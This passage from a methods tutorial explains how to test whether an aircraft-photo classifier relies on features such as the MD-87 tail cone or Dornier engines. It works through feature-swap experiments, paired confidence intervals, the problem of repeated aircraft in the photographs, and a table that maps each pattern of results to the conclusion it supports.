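For the propeller:

- difference = (70 − 4) ÷ 200 = 0.33
- standard error = √(74 − 4,356 ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = 0.036
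- interval = 0.33 ± 0.071, or about 26 to 40 points

The formula is only approximate when b + c is small, so it's worth checking the tail cone result another way. If the two swaps were equally disruptive, each of the 16 photographs that responded to only one of them would be equally likely to have responded to either. A fair coin tossed 16 times gives a split of 10 to 6 or more uneven about 45% of the time, so this result is no evidence of a difference.

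The model may still rely on the cone to some extent. A true difference of 5 points would fit these counts, and it would mean that the cone decides the label in about one photograph in 20. The effect is probably below 6 points, and therefore below the 10 points chosen in advance. The test would need about 760 photographs to narrow the interval to 2 points either side, assuming labels changed at the same rates.

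The limit applies only to label changes when every other cue remains in place. The second measure may still show that the cone shifts the scores.

Both intervals also assume that the photographs are independent, which is doubtful. Only 75 MD-87s were ever built, according to Airliner Cafe, so a hundred photographs of them must show some aircraft more than once. If every aircraft appeared twice and always gave the same result, the 200 photographs would give only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the interval for the tail cone would widen to about −3.5 to 7.5 points. A safer method is to draw aircraft at random instead of photographs, with repeats allowed, recalculate the difference each time and see how much it varies. The same problem arises with the Dorniers, since only a little over 100 of each exist.

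The propeller result is clear, but 124 of the 200 labels stayed the same after the engine was changed. The two Dorniers have the same dimensions, so it is hard to see what legitimate evidence could explain the unchanged labels. The classifier may have used the livery, the background, or a trace of the original engine left by the edit. The tester could check the livery and the background by swapping each separately.

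### Changing the tail cone and the fuselage length together

The tail cone may have had little effect because fuselage length leads the model to the same classification, like the redundant cues in the toy classifier. The tester checks this by changing both features together.

The frame counts in Airliner Cafe's guide show where the extra length is. A DC-9-50 has five more fuselage frames than a DC-9-30 ahead of the wing and four more behind it. An MD-87 has two more than a DC-9-50 ahead of the wing and four fewer behind. The MD-87 is therefore seven frames longer than the DC-9-30, all of them ahead of the wing. Each frame is 19 inches long, which gives 133 inches, or 11 ft 1 in, exactly the difference between the published lengths. (The guide also puts the MD-87 at 13 frames shorter than the longer MD-80s. That would be 20 ft 7 in, but the published lengths differ by only about 17 ft, so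 a tester should check the counts against the manufacturer's drawings.)

To shorten an MD-87, the editor removes this section and moves the nose back. To lengthen a DC-9-30, the editor inserts a section with the right number of windows. Airlines often paint their names on this part of the fuselage, so cutting it may remove a few letters. Aircraft with a plain forward fuselage avoid this problem.

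Cutting and rejoining the fuselage could change labels by itself. The tester therefore rebuilds the fuselage in every version, either at its original length or at the other variant's length, and combines each with a same-variant or a cross-variant cone. All four versions then have the same kinds of seams. Suppose that the labels change in these numbers out of 200:

| | Same-variant cone | Cross-variant cone | Effect of cone shape |
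|---|---|---|---|
| Original length | 12 (6%) | 16 (8%) | 2 points |
| Other variant's length | 30 (15%) | 80 (40%) | 25 points |

At the original length, the cone's shape makes almost no difference. When the length matches the other variant, the cone's shape changes a quarter of the labels. If 55 photographs in the second row change label only with the cross-variant cone and 5 only with the same-variant cone, the paired formula gives an interval of about 18 to 32 points. The classifier therefore uses the cone, but the length usually makes it unnecessary.

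The effect of the cone is 25 − 2 = 23 points larger when the length is misleading. To get an interval for this difference, the tester takes each photograph and subtracts the cone's effect at the original length from its effect at the other length, then calculates the average and standard error of the results. A negative difference would mean that the cone matters more when the length agrees with it, as in a classifier that needs both cues.

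A small effect in both rows would still not show whether the model uses the tail cone, because the engines, the fin and the strakes also identify the correct variant. The tester could add a third feature, such as the engines, which would double the versions from four to eight. A sensible first choice would be whichever feature lowers the score most when swapped alone.

### From results to conclusions

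If the single swap and the joint edits both have little effect on the labels or scores, a linear probe can show whether the network encodes the cone's shape. As with the crop network, the photographs should show MD-80s from airlines that used both cones.

The table below gives the conclusion that each pattern of results supports. The checks on visibility, learning and editing come first because a lack of effect on the classifier means little if any of them fails.

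| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| People can't identify the feature at the input size, and a network trained on crops of that size does no better than chance | Feature not visible. The test says nothing about whether the classifier would use it in larger pictures. |
| People can identify the feature, but the crop network does no better than chance | Not shown to be learnable. The crop network may need more photographs or a different design. |
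| The crop network recognises real cones but does not respond to swapped ones | The edit failed, or the crop network learned something other than the cone. No conclusion about the classifier. |
| Same-variant and cross-variant swaps both change many labels, at similar rates | The editing disturbs the classifier too much to measure reliance on the feature. |
| The cross-variant swap changes clearly more labels than the other two swaps | The classifier relies on the feature in photographs like these, by an amount within the interval. |
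| The effect appears in only one livery or viewpoint | Reliance shown only under that condition. Paint or another side effect of the swap may explain it. |
| Labels hardly change, but scores move consistently towards the other variant | The classifier uses the feature, but other cues usually outweigh it. |
| The feature has little effect alone but a large one when another cue is misleading | Redundant. The classifier uses the feature, but the other cue can usually replace it. |
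| Neither single nor joint edits have a measurable effect, but a probe can read the feature from the activations | Encoded but unused, as far as these edits can show. Any reliance is probably below the upper end of the interval. |
| Neither single nor joint edits have a measurable effect, and a probe fails | No evidence that the network encodes the feature. It may still do so in a form that the probe can't read. |
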